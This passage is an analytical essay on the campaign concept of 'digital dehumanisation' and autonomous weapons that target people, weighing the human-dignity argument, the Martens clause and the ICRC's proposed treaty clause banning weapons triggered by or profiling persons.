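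Nolan made the bolder claim that automating the decision to kill is "the only logical end" of digital dehumanisation. This is doubtful as a prediction, because buyers of one weapon that could do this chose not to use it that way. *Machines not targeting people*, an Article 36 podcast (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), discussed the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun that can fire at people without human intervention. According to an engineer who worked on it, all the customers had asked for a version in which a person must approve the shot, because they feared the gun would make a mistake.

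More recently, the campaign has described a causal chain that Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025* calls "the pipeline of harm". It starts with collecting personal data without informed consent, continues with misusing the data for control, and ends with feeding it into algorithms that can target individuals. The chain fits decision-support systems that search databases for suspected combatants, which the campaign has now added to its mandate, but not a sentry gun that fires at any warm, moving shape. The gun needs no stored information about anyone, so stricter rules on data collection would not stop it.

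### Dehumanisation, objectification and automated decisions

In psychology, dehumanisation usually means something that happens in a person's mind. In 2006 the psychologist Nick Haslam distinguished two forms. In the first, people liken others to animals and deny them qualities thought to separate humans from other species, such as self-restraint and moral sense. War propaganda that portrays the enemy as vermin is an example. In the second, people liken others to machines and deny them warmth, emotion and individuality. The linguist Bender (2024) encountered this form when people asked how they could know that she was not just a "stochastic parrot", her term for a language model that strings words together without regard to meaning.

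Digital dehumanisation resembles the machine kind, but it requires no dehumanising attitude. Software that matches a heat signature has no attitude towards its target, and the engineer who wrote it may respect everyone it could be used against. Bender's questioners had such an attitude, but they did not use data to make a decision about her. The attitude and the use of data may well be connected in practice. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article comparing autonomous weapons with historical cases of systematic killing, argues that such methods encourage people to devalue those they target. If so, targeting people through data could produce the attitude, but showing this would require evidence about what soldiers come to feel.

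Objectification means treating a person as a thing. Minor and colleagues use the word for what happens when a weapon matches someone to a target profile, but the idea is much older and broader, and objectification does not require data. A gunman who uses a hostage as a shield treats the hostage as an object, even though he knows the hostage is human and relies on others to see that too. Digital dehumanisation is better understood as one way of objectifying people, through measurement and automated matching.

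Data-protection law is the closest legal parallel. Nolan quotes Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is narrower than the campaign's definition. It sets a threshold of significance, whereas the campaign's definition covers any harm. The word "solely" also excludes decisions in which a person has a real say, whereas automation may "replace" some human involvement without eliminating all of it. Finally, the regulation protects only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, and a sensor can register a passer-by without collecting any.

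### Bias, and what remains without it

Campaigners often mention algorithmic bias and digital dehumanisation together. Stop Killer Robots' *RightsCon* (2021), an account of a panel held that June, reports that Mutale Nkonde of AI for the People called racial discrimination one aspect of digital dehumanisation and spoke of "old racism using new machines". Minor pointed out that face recognition makes more errors with women and people of colour. These are serious objections to a weapon that targets people, but they differ from the objection to reducing people to data.

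Suppose a sentry gun mistakes civilians for soldiers in 10% of encounters with one ethnic group and 2% of encounters with another. Engineers can remove this bias by collecting more representative data, then retraining and retesting the software until the two rates are equal. With much more work they might, in principle, reduce both to zero. But the gun would still fire because a set of readings matched a profile, without anyone having considered the person who produced them. This would meet all four parts of the definition as fully as before. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* therefore calls the dehumanisation "inherent" in systems that target humans.

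Software probably cannot tell civilians from combatants with perfect accuracy. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist on the same RightsCon panel, argued that this task is unlike telling cats from dogs, because it depends on people's identities and relations to one another. But the objection about dehumanisation does not depend on accuracy, so a promise that the next version of the software will be better does not answer it. For the same reason, campaigners cannot support the objection with error rates. They have to persuade people that the process is wrong in itself, which is the subject of the argument about dignity.

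### Four cases

The table applies the definition to two uses of software outside war, an old weapon, and a killing in which no machine makes or informs the decision.

| Case | Data takes the person's place | Data drives the decision | Harm | Human involvement or responsibility removed or replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated loan refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Face-recognition arrest that an officer confirms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on what the officer checks |
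| Anti-personnel landmine | Only if pressure on a fuse counts as data | Only if pressure on a fuse counts as data | Yes | Yes |
| Soldier who shoots on a stereotype | No | No | Yes | No |

The loan refusal meets every part of the definition, which suggests that the definition is too wide. Many applicants would rather deal with software than with a bank manager who dislikes their accent, and few people would call a correct refusal dehumanising in the way a massacre is. The campaign would probably reply that the harms differ in severity, and Connolly does accept that automated decisions about people are "not always problematic". But the definition does not separate the problematic decisions from the rest, so the campaign needs a separate argument about severity to explain why only the weapon should be banned.

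If the arresting officer compares the photograph with the suspect's face and checks where he was that day, a human being has made the decision with a computer's help. If she confirms every match, she is in the position of the person at Article 36's fire button. Nolan gives the real example of a risk-assessment tool that American immigration authorities changed in 2017 so that it always recommended detaining undocumented immigrants. Officers could override the recommendation, but few did, and detentions rose sharply. The campaign surely counts such cases as digital dehumanisation, since Connolly's examples include wrongful arrests based on face recognition, even though police officers made those arrests. Article 36's *AI-based targeting in armed conflict* proposes rules to stop AI-driven systems from being "the primary basis for life and death decisions", which could serve as a test. "Primary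 basis" is clearer than "removes or replaces", although an investigator would still have to find out what the officer relied on.

The landmine is a difficult case for the word "digital". A simple mine has a mechanical fuse that detonates it when enough weight presses down. It collects no personal data, stores nothing and calculates nothing. If the pressure on the fuse does not count as data, the definition is too narrow, because it excludes the weapon least able to distinguish a soldier from a child or a cow. A manufacturer could also avoid the accusation of digital dehumanisation by making its sensors cruder. If the pressure does count as data, "digital" adds nothing, because the definition would also cover a medieval mantrap.

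The campaign would probably say that the mine counts. Connolly includes weight among the sensor data that autonomous weapons may use, and Minor cited anti-personnel mines as existing sensor-based weapons that target people. Including mines is sensible when designing a ban, since what matters to the victim is that a physical signal triggered the weapon without anyone deciding to attack, but it makes "digital" a slightly misleading name for the wrong.

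The hardest case for the campaign is the soldier who sees a male figure of about fighting age near the front line, assumes that he is a combatant and kills him. The victim is a boy of 15. Sarah Shoker, another member of the RightsCon panel, described how the category of "military-aged males" can lead those choosing targets to treat boys that young as combatants. The soldier has paid no more attention to the boy as an individual than a sensor would have, yet his act meets only one of the four parts. If his army programmed the same assumption into a weapon, as a target profile of adult height and male build, the killing would meet all four.

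Campaigners could accept this result, because they never claimed that digital dehumanisation was the only kind of dehumanisation. They could also point to two differences. A court can try the soldier, whereas responsibility for the weapon's shot may be hard to assign. The soldier might also have hesitated, looked again and noticed that he was aiming at a child, while Connolly stresses that autonomous weapons cannot doubt or question themselves. But this soldier did not look again, so the second difference is a reason to prefer soldiers to machines only if soldiers sometimes do, or if being able to look again matters morally even when nobody does it.

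## Is it worse to be killed by a machine? The dignity argument and its critics

Suppose an autonomous gun guards a stretch of front line. An enemy soldier carrying a rifle walks into range, with no intention of surrendering. The gun's sensors match him to its target profile, and it shoots him. No civilian is nearby, and a human soldier in the gun's place could lawfully have shot him. Stop Killer Robots calls reducing people to data and attacking them "the ultimate form of digital dehumanisation", which implies that something is wrong here even though the gun hit a lawful target. Campaigners usually explain this wrong by appealing to human dignity, the worth every person has regardless of conduct, status or side in a war.

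Christof Heyns, the former UN special rapporteur, gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017). He asked two questions about autonomous weapons. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether they hit the right targets at least as reliably as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", is a question of principle that remains open even if they can. The case of the soldier at the front line raises only the second question, because the targeting followed the law.

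### The argument in four steps

Defenders of the argument phrase it in different ways, but most versions have roughly this structure:

1. To kill someone permissibly, somebody must recognise that person as a human being whose life has value.
2. A machine that matches sensor data to a target profile cannot recognise anyone in this way.
3. Nobody else does so at the time of the attack.
4. The killing therefore violates the person's dignity, even if the person is a lawful target.

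In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) bases the demand for recognition on a 1972 essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that whatever we intentionally do to other people, even in war, must be aimed at them as subjects. Soldiers can meet this requirement when they shoot enemies who are fighting and spare prisoners who are not, because both choices respond to something about the person. On this view, the rule of distinction is a way of respecting people as well as reducing deaths. When a machine selects the target, Sparrow writes, no one seems to decide whether that person should live or die.

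Heyns argues from human rights law. He compares autonomous weapons with a mandatory death penalty, under which legislators decide in advance that everyone convicted of a certain crime must die, and no judge may consider the particular case. He also cites a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down to save lives on the ground. In his view, people who program an autonomous weapon likewise make life-and-death decisions based on hypothetical scenarios.

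Peter Asaro, co-founder of ICRAC, thinks the law of war presupposes that those who fight are human. He considers human review of lethal force a moral requirement even if an automated process performs measurably better. The German researchers Rosert and Sauer object in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that an autonomous weapon "has no conception of what it means to take a human life". In 2019 they advised campaigners to put dignity ahead of the claim that the weapons cannot tell soldiers from civilians, because better software might one day make that claim false.

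Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) is the most explicit about timing. It argues that developers reduce potential targets to data points long before any attack, so nobody considers the value of the individual's life at that stage or when the weapon fires.

### Artillery, mines and cruise missiles

Armies have long killed people without seeing them. In Sparrow's example, an officer who launches a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away is unlikely to know who will die there. If killing is permissible only when the killer recognises each victim, much of modern warfare already violates human dignity, and autonomous weapons add little new.

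Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, doubts that even soldiers at close range have the time or mental space in battle to reflect on the value of a life, and observes that those who shoot to survive see the other person as little more than an obstacle. If so, a ban based on dignity could rule out human soldiers as well. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on any property that all autonomous weapons have, that nothing else has, and that always offends dignity.

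Defenders can answer with a weaker requirement. Heyns asks only that someone involved in the attack deliberate about whether force is really necessary in this case, not that anyone reflect on every shot. An artillery officer who shells a trench can meet this requirement. She doesn't know the soldiers' names, but she knows that people are in the trench this morning, decides to kill them, and can stop if they raise a white flag. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) makes a similar point about "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there but still understand what it means to kill a person.

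Landmines fail even this weaker requirement, since nobody decides anything about the person who steps on one. Campaigners can accept this, because they want mines banned too. Sparrow suspects that comparing autonomous weapons with mines may make people more uncomfortable about mines instead of reassuring them about autonomous weapons.

Heyns concedes that some soldiers have no sense of the value of life, but points out that a machine can never have it. Lim replies that a capacity is not enough if nobody exercises it. He seems right about the individual shot, since a soldier who could have felt pity but didn't gave the victim nothing more than a machine would have. But a law has to cover many attacks, and in some of them a soldier might feel pity. Courts similarly insist on human judges, even though some barely listen, because others do. This is a good reason to require a human, but it means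 that a machine's victim has lost only a chance of recognition, since a human attacker might not have given it either.

Heyns thinks that losing the hope of mercy affects the dignity of everyone who might one day be a target. People who face a human enemy can hope for mercy, however unlikely it is. In December 1943, for example, the German pilot Franz Stigler came across a damaged Allied bomber that he could have shot down, and escorted it to safety instead.

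### What if the victims do not care?

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher finds all this irrelevant to the people whose dignity is at stake. In a passage that Lim quotes, Birnbacher writes that victims threatened by a bomber would not care whether it was manned. He holds that dignity belongs to individuals and consists of a few basic rights, such as the right not to suffer severe humiliation and the right to a minimum of freedom.

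Lim also rejects the dignity argument, but not for this reason. In the film *The Truman Show*, a man lives contentedly without knowing that his whole life is a television programme. The producers humiliate him, although he never feels humiliated. If so, an autonomous weapon could also violate the dignity of someone who dies without knowing what fired.

Birnbacher accepts that autonomous weapons could violate the dignity of civilians who live in dread of them, especially if the weapons are unpredictable and only one side has them. But remote-controlled drones can cause similar dread. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey reaches a similar conclusion in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), although she supports a ban. She thinks that autonomous weapons compromise human dignity, but that other weapons do too, and that "dignity" has too many meanings to be the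 only basis for a ban. She finds the limits of the technology a more convincing argument.

Rosert and Sauer answer that proportionality and unnecessary suffering are also vague concepts, yet they are cornerstones of humanitarian law. This is a fair reply to the complaint about vagueness, but Birnbacher and Heyns disagree even about the central case, in which a machine kills a lawful target quickly and without error.

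### Can the commander do the recognising?

Lim also challenges the assumption that machines can never have the necessary emotions, arguing that a mind may not need a biological brain, just as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings. But a gun that matches heat and shape to a profile has no such emotions, even if other machines could. For existing weapons, the claim that the machine cannot recognise anyone is therefore the least controversial part of the argument.

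A more serious objection is that the gun does not need to recognise anyone, because it is only a tool. Sparrow points out that the relationship that matters may be between the officer who launches the weapon and the people the officer intends to kill. In *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, the Swiss politician Cottier (2023) treats the weapon as a tool and holds its user responsible, as Roff and Moyes do.

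Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming a system whose exact actions nobody can know is "really the same" as deciding to kill in the moment. Sparrow adds that the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its user's intention. But he suspects that this applies only to machines more sophisticated than some now in development.

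The answer probably depends on how the commander uses the weapon. A commander who sees a platoon advancing and switches on the weapon for five minutes has considered those soldiers about as much as an artillery officer considers the people in a trench. If the commander leaves it running for a month, nobody has made a decision about a soldier who appears on the twentieth day and may be trying to desert.

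Heyns accepts that a weapon under meaningful human control does not violate dignity. He gives the example of a machine that enters a building and kills an enemy commander a person identified shortly before, without killing the civilians a bomb would have killed. His argument therefore supports a requirement of control, not a ban on every weapon that uses sensors to find people. Human Rights Watch wants both, so it has to argue that reducing people to data is wrong in itself.

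Sparrow offers another way to save the dignity argument. Even if commanders have a relationship with the people their weapons kill, it may be one of disrespect. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead soldier no suffering, but it is a war crime because of what it expresses. What counts as mutilation depends partly on convention, and Sparrow thinks that, under present conventions, sending a robot to kill people treats them "like vermin". On this view, even the commander who watches the platoon would be acting wrongly. But it also implies that much of the disrespect would disappear if people came to regard autonomous weapons as ordinary. Sparrow admits that the theoretical foundations are weaker than critics of the weapons have sometimes claimed, although he considers them strong enough to justify a ban.

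### Would machines kill fewer civilians?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in war than soldiers do, because they need not protect themselves and feel neither fear nor anger. Heyns takes this seriously. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot at once, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. Lim recalls that in 2007 an American helicopter gunner in Iraq mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. One psychologist attributes the mistake to emotion distorting what the gunner saw.

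The lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, accuses critics of comparing machines with an idealised soldier who perceives accurately and thinks rationally. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) proposes that armies may use an autonomous weapon in a given combat situation only if it can comply with humanitarian law there at least as well as human soldiers. Autonomous weapons may never meet this test in close fighting in cities, but they could soon meet it at sea or in the air. Heller sees no moral reason to reject a weapon that passes if rejecting it would mean more civilian deaths.

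Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will morally outperform people "an article of faith". They trace Heller's figure of nearly 95% accuracy in detecting weapons to a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls and hotels. Heller agrees that corporate claims deserve scepticism, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. This is reasonable, but it assumes that somebody can check the state's evidence before the weapon reaches the battlefield.

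Sparrow objects to using soldiers' actual behaviour as the standard, because soldiers who negligently kill two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse themselves by pointing out that others kill three. He also considers the suggestion that civilians might prefer robots to badly trained 19-year-olds with guns, and replies that their consent would be coerced, since the army threatens them either way. Such consent would not justify the attack, but if the army is coming regardless, the civilians' preference still seems a good reason to send whichever is less dangerous to them.

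Heyns admits that banning full autonomy might lead to a very large number of deaths, but he answers that human rights are not about numbers. He thinks giving machines power over life and death is wrong even if it would save people, just as torture is. The comparison is not very close, because torturers inflict a terrible harm that their victim would otherwise escape, whereas the enemy may lawfully kill a soldier at the front line anyway. It is hard to ask civilians to die so that a human rather than a machine decides to kill that soldier.

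A more practical reply is that armies can often have the accuracy without making the weapon autonomous. Sharkey notes that they could give human commanders the information from better sensors. The dilemma then remains only where people are too slow or have lost contact with the weapon.

Critics also expect machines to kill people whom soldiers would have spared. Heyns says that force must now be legal and a human being must consider it warranted. An autonomous weapon removes the second requirement. Human Rights Watch cites research by a retired US Army Ranger, who found that most men have an intense resistance to killing. Heller thinks that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane, and that human compassion comes with hatred and bias. Settling this dispute would require knowing how often soldiers spare people and how often they murder them. But the dispute is about consequences,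 so settling it would not show whether death by machine is undignified.

### The target, the killer's side and society

The argument so far has concerned the target, but people who appeal to dignity often make two further claims. The first is that delegating killing to machines morally damages the side that does so. Heyns thinks that people lose the ability to act as moral agents when machines kill in their name. The second is that society becomes coarser over time because nobody has to bear the burden of killing. The table shows how well each claim withstands the main objections.

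| Objection | The killing wrongs the target | It morally damages the killer's side | It coarsens society |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artillery also kills people nobody sees | Survives if someone need only decide about the people who are there | Weakened, because gunners are remote from their victims too | Weakened, because remote warfare may already have this effect |
| The commander can do the recognising | Fails for short, well-informed attacks, unless the method itself expresses disrespect; survives for long missions | Fails if the commander takes full responsibility | Survives, because few people would share the burden |
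| Victims do not care what kills them | Survives if people can suffer an indignity without feeling it | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Machines may kill fewer civilians | Survives, but the lives saved may matter more | Survives, but is hard to put before civilians' lives | Survives if the weapons lead to more or longer wars |

The claim about the killer's side is the least persuasive on its own. Human Rights Watch writes of the anguish and psychological burden of soldiers who kill, but sparing them that burden might seem kind. The burden is worth keeping mainly if it makes people more careful about killing, and in that case the real concern is for the victims.

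Rosert and Sauer focus on the society that uses the weapons. They argue that wars already put little political or financial strain on democracies, and that if killing no longer weighs on any soldier's conscience either, these societies may lose touch with basic humanitarian norms. Heyns adds that people who have lived through war teach their children and grandchildren what harm it does, and he fears that humans will have less incentive to prevent wars that machines fight for them.

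Birnbacher objects to attributing dignity to humanity as a whole, but the claim about society can be made without the word because it is a prediction about how people will behave. As a prediction, it also answers Heller on his own terms, since a weapon that halves the civilian deaths in each war still increases the total if it leads to three times as many wars. However, nobody can test the prediction in advance, and it is hardly specific to autonomous weapons. Sparrow observes that remote-controlled weapons may also make war more likely by keeping a country's own soldiers out of danger.

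### The Martens clause

Campaigners often turn to the Martens clause to give the dignity argument legal weight. The clause, named after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens, first appeared in the preamble to a Hague convention of 1899. Under the modern version, in Additional Protocol I, people not covered by a specific treaty rule are still protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

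Human Rights Watch reads the principles of humanity as obliging states to respect human dignity. On this reading, autonomous weapons would conflict with the clause if they violate dignity, even though no treaty mentions them. Campaigners can also appeal to public conscience. According to ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, almost everyone who considers the idea of machines deciding to kill finds it abhorrent, and surveys tend to find majorities against the weapons.

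Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon illegal by itself or only prevents governments from arguing that anything no treaty forbids is allowed. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology, but it did not conclude that using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in every circumstance.

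Governments that think existing law already covers autonomous weapons can add that the clause fills no gap. Campaigners have a good answer, because the rules of distinction and proportionality do not expressly settle whether a machine may select a person to kill.

Public conscience is harder to apply. The clause does not specify whose conscience counts or how widely people must share an objection. Opinion might also shift if the weapons turned out to save civilians, and a ban based on public revulsion would then lose its basis. The philosopher Patrick Lin, whose doubts Sharkey reports, concluded only that the meanings of dignity and the clause both needed further work.

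Rosert and Sauer consider the appeal to the clause worthwhile, but they worry that it will draw campaigners into another legal dispute and would rather make the moral case directly. The Geneva talks had given them little encouragement, since none of the ten possible guiding principles in the experts' report of August 2018 mentioned human dignity. The clause is probably more useful to campaigners as a reason to make new law than as proof that the weapons are already illegal. Governments can act on widespread revulsion by agreeing to a treaty, whereas a court would first have to decide what public conscience requires.

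## From digital dehumanisation to a ban on weapons that target people

Nobody can inspect a weapon for dehumanisation, so campaigners who wanted a law against it had to name something that an engineer could find in the weapon or that a soldier could avoid doing with it. They chose the target profile, the set of sensor readings that a system treats as a target, and proposed a ban on profiles that represent people. Article 36 published the proposal in August 2019, fifteen months before Stop Killer Robots put "digital dehumanisation" into its statement of values.

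### Target profiles

In Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019), Richard Moyes divided weapons by what their users specify. An artillery officer specifies where and when a shell should land, whereas the user of a sensor-based weapon specifies a kind of thing, such as a vehicle with a hot engine, and the sensors determine the time and place. A sensor-based weapon always needs a target profile, because without one it would have no basis for firing at one moment rather than another. A rule about profiles would therefore apply equally to a spring-loaded mine and a drone that runs a neural network, and delegates would not first have to agree on what "autonomous" means.

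A profile only approximates what the designer had in mind. Moyes gave the example of an anti-personnel mine that detonates under anything heavier than 10 kg, which includes soldiers, children and farm animals. An anti-vehicle mine might need 150 kg. In practice, the two types of mine differ in their weight threshold and the amount of explosive they contain. Diplomats have already argued about such thresholds, because some anti-vehicle mines have fuses so sensitive that a person could set them off.

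Moyes had two objections to profiles of people. The weapon kills them merely as "producers or possessors of certain sensor-identifiable characteristics", which he thought risked further dehumanising conflict. Its sensors also have no reliable marker of combatant status to detect, because people can gain or lose that status without changing their appearance. He therefore suggested prohibiting profiles that represent people in any form.

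He also described a weaker rule, under which armies could use such profiles only in areas from which they had effectively excluded civilians. This rule would not protect a wounded soldier inside the area. If states refused a full ban, he thought they could hardly refuse to ban profiles based on age, race or gender. The law on international armed conflicts does not expressly rule out such profiles.

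### Two arguments for the same ban

In October 2023, Stop Killer Robots argued that states should prohibit systems that use sensors to target humans directly, because of the digital dehumanisation inherent in them and the other moral and legal problems they raise. It also called for a ban on systems that people cannot use with meaningful human control, and a duty to ensure such control over all others. Earlier that year in Geneva, Austria and Palestine had proposed bans on systems designed or used to target humans.

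The Red Cross separately came to the same position, recommending a ban on autonomous weapons "designed or used to apply force against persons" (ICRC, 2021). Its ethical reason was to safeguard humanity, and its legal reason was to uphold the protection of civilians and of combatants *hors de combat* (those who have surrendered or can no longer fight).

Since then, the ICRC's published case has become mostly legal. Its position paper on autonomous weapons, first published in October 2025, leaves the ethical questions aside. In it, the ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using these weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of violations. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base is a lawful target during the theft if the purpose is to help the enemy, but not if it is to make money. Sensor data would look the same for both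 thefts. There is also no agreed signal for surrender. Canada and the United States are among the states that take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender.

The ICRC adds that an army could violate the ban on denying quarter by sending a swarm of weapons that keep striking wounded or surrendering soldiers because they cannot recognise them as such. The ban forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

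In its working paper of August 2026, the ICRC gives two further reasons. Police forces might acquire the weapons, although human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. Armed groups, criminals and terrorists might acquire or modify them too.

The working paper does not use the word "dehumanisation", and the argument hardly depends on it. The law already protects a wounded soldier, so a government can accept the ICRC's reasons without taking a view on whether sensors offend human dignity. The legal argument is more likely to persuade governments now, but the battlefield part of it would be much weaker if engineers built a machine that recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened conscript does. Such a machine would not weaken the moral objection in the same way, so that objection would last longer.

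### Paragraph 35 bis, clause by clause

The ICRC also drafted a clause for insertion after paragraph 35 of the Geneva elements. It would prohibit lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) that are designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" sets them off, or whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons".

The description of the trigger comes almost word for word from the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which defines an anti-personnel mine as one "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person". The two texts differ in other ways.

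| | Mine Ban Treaty | Paragraph 35 bis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon | A mine | A lethal autonomous weapon system |
| Test | How it is designed | How it is designed or used |
| Trigger | Presence, proximity or contact of a person | The same, or a target profile that represents people |
| Harm | Must incapacitate, injure or kill | Not mentioned, apart from the word "lethal" |
| Vehicles | Mines designed for vehicles are not anti-personnel mines merely because they have devices against tampering | Not mentioned |
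| Forbidden acts | Use, development, production, acquisition, stockpiling, retention and transfer | Development and use |

The prohibition would apply "in all circumstances", so an army could not claim an exception for a fenced area or a desperate defence. But it would only forbid states to "develop and use" anti-personnel autonomous weapons, so a government could buy them abroad and store them without breaking the rule. "Develop or use" would be safer wording, because a hostile lawyer could argue that a state must do both to break the rule as written.

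"Designed or used" suits software better than the treaty's "designed" would. A manufacturer usually fixes a mine's fuse in the factory, but soldiers may be able to load a new profile into a gun its maker intended for shooting down drones. In that case, only the soldiers would have broken the rule.

The clause also has no qualifier such as "primarily". The CCW's 1996 mine protocol defines an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person, which lets a manufacturer claim that a mine has another main purpose. The Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word. In 2019 a German army paper brought a similar qualification into the debate on autonomous weapons by focusing on those primarily intended for use against persons.

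The campaign's definition of digital dehumanisation requires someone to decide whether pressure on a fuse counts as data. The ICRC avoids this difficulty by borrowing from the mine treaty. Under paragraph 35 bis, a weapon is covered if a person's presence or contact triggers it, however crude the sensor.

The second half of the clause is harder to apply. A profile of a particular face clearly represents a person. It is less clear whether the profile does when a munition homes in on a mobile phone, because the phone may be in a drawer or in the hands of the owner's son. If the army treats the phone as a stand-in for its owner, the profile presumably represents the owner. An army might also program a weapon to attack rifles and insist that a rifle is equipment. That argument looks like an evasion, since people carry the rifles on a battlefield, but the word "represents" does not plainly exclude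 it. A treaty would therefore need to define the word.

### A tank crew, a pilot and a border gun

A munition might search for the shape and heat of a type of tank and find one with four people inside. It would fall outside the clause because it responds to the tank and would strike an empty one too, even though the tank would not be there without its crew. The ICRC evidently intends this, because it lists tanks among the objects that armies could still target with autonomous weapons. Moyes had likewise distinguished opposing profiles of people from opposing every weapon whose use harms people.

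A sentence on vehicles, like the one in the Mine Ban Treaty, would still help. Without that sentence, a government that disliked the clause could claim it outlaws every autonomous weapon used against crewed vehicles.

The moral argument is harder to apply to the tank. Nobody considered the four crew members as individuals before the munition struck. If that is what wrongs the infantryman next to the tank, it seems to wrong the crew as well. A campaigner could reply that the machine classified only the tank as a target, not the crew, but this difference may matter little to the crew. The legal argument explains the distinction better, because a tank remains a military objective for longer than a soldier can be relied on to remain a lawful target, although the tank's crew may be trying to surrender when the munition arrives.

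A pilot in a military jet is in much the same position as the tank crew until ejecting. The law forbids attacking someone who parachutes from an aircraft in distress. An air-defence system that is set to detect a jet's speed and radar signature will not fire at the parachute. If its profile is so loose that it fires at anything in the sky, the pilot may trigger it. It is unclear whether the clause covers people who trigger a weapon by accident. If it does, it forbids some badly designed weapons against objects. If not, armies have less reason to tighten their profiles. The old dispute about sensitive mine fuses suggests that states would argue about this too.

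The clearest case is a border gun that fires at any warm, moving, adult-sized shape. The clause should cover this gun even if its maker argues that it detects heat rather than people and would also fire at a deer, because a mine that cannot distinguish a soldier from an animal is still an anti-personnel mine. If a guard has to approve every shot, however, the gun is not autonomous and the clause does not apply, even if the guard never refuses one.

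The clause has another limit in the case of the gun, because the CCW deals with armed conflict and most people who cross a guarded border are not taking part in one. Human Rights Watch expects autonomous weapons to be used in law enforcement, and according to the Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, IHL would often not be the primary legal framework for these weapons. Including the words "in all circumstances" in the clause cannot widen the scope of the convention itself. A ban on development might help, but a government could say that it was developing the gun only for its border police. A separate treaty that also applied in peacetime would avoid the problem.

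### Objections to the ban

In Geneva, governments argued much more about human control than about targeting people. Varella (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2* that some delegations opposed concepts that do not appear in existing IHL. That objection applies even more strongly to paragraph 35 bis, because a soldier who is still fighting is a lawful target and a ban on targeting people would therefore be new. The ICRC itself describes its additions as complementary to existing law.

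In the dispute over control, Pakistan answered the objection by saying that states should ask whether the safeguards meet this century's challenges, not whether the words are already in IHL. History supports this reply, since states banned blinding lasers even though it remained legal to shoot and kill the same soldiers. The ICRC also points out that bans on weapons for use against people have not stopped armies from developing similar weapons for use against equipment, such as anti-vehicle mines.

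Another objection is that a ban could be treated as sufficient. The German army paper suggested that it would be enough to prohibit a narrow class of lethal anti-personnel systems, which left out weapons with several purposes and those that apply force by "less-lethal" means. In Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), Maya Brehm supported a ban but warned against using it to avoid regulating all other autonomous weapons. Weapons aimed at objects also kill people inside and near them, and most of the concerns about control apply to these weapons too.

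Brehm also answered two practical proposals. The first was to keep everyone out of the area where the weapon operates, as armies do with fenced minefields. She feared that people who strayed into the area would have to show that they were not targets, whereas the law presumes that they are civilians until there is evidence otherwise. The second was to develop software that recognises civilians and the wounded, which she thought treated a legal judgement as if it were a calculation.

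Moyes objected more concretely to a similar idea, a weapon that does not fire when it detects an ambulance. He pointed out that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances and that their markings are not always visible, and he argued that civilians should not have to carry a recognisable sign to be safe.

Despite these arguments, a machine might do better than soldiers in some settings. A flat ban would exclude that machine too, which could lead to more deaths. Probably the best defence of the ban is that outsiders could check compliance with a ban on a type of profile more easily than they could check an army's assurance that its software recognises surrender.

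### What the Geneva drafts left out

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 contained no ban on targeting people. It prohibited weapons that nobody could use lawfully, weapons whose effects users could not anticipate and limit as IHL requires, and attacks on civilians. It would not have prohibited a weapon that reliably attacked only enemy soldiers who were still fighting. The draft's provisions on bias came closest to the campaign's concerns, but they covered only steps by states to prevent and reduce *unintended* bias, including in data sets.

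Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that in January 2026 some observers asked for an explicit ban on weapons that target people. By then the chair was urging delegations not to suggest new ideas. The July draft still had no such ban, and it no longer included the restriction to "military objectives by nature" that the ICRC found in earlier versions.

Under the law, objects can also become military objectives through their location (a hill), purpose (a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross) or use (a hotel while troops sleep there). Because their status can change before a weapon strikes, the ICRC proposed restoring the restriction as paragraph 36(b) bis.

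The ICRC was sensible to ask for both paragraphs, including the ban on targeting people. Although the legal definition is about objects, a government could argue that enemy soldiers are military objectives too, and that a soldier is one by nature.

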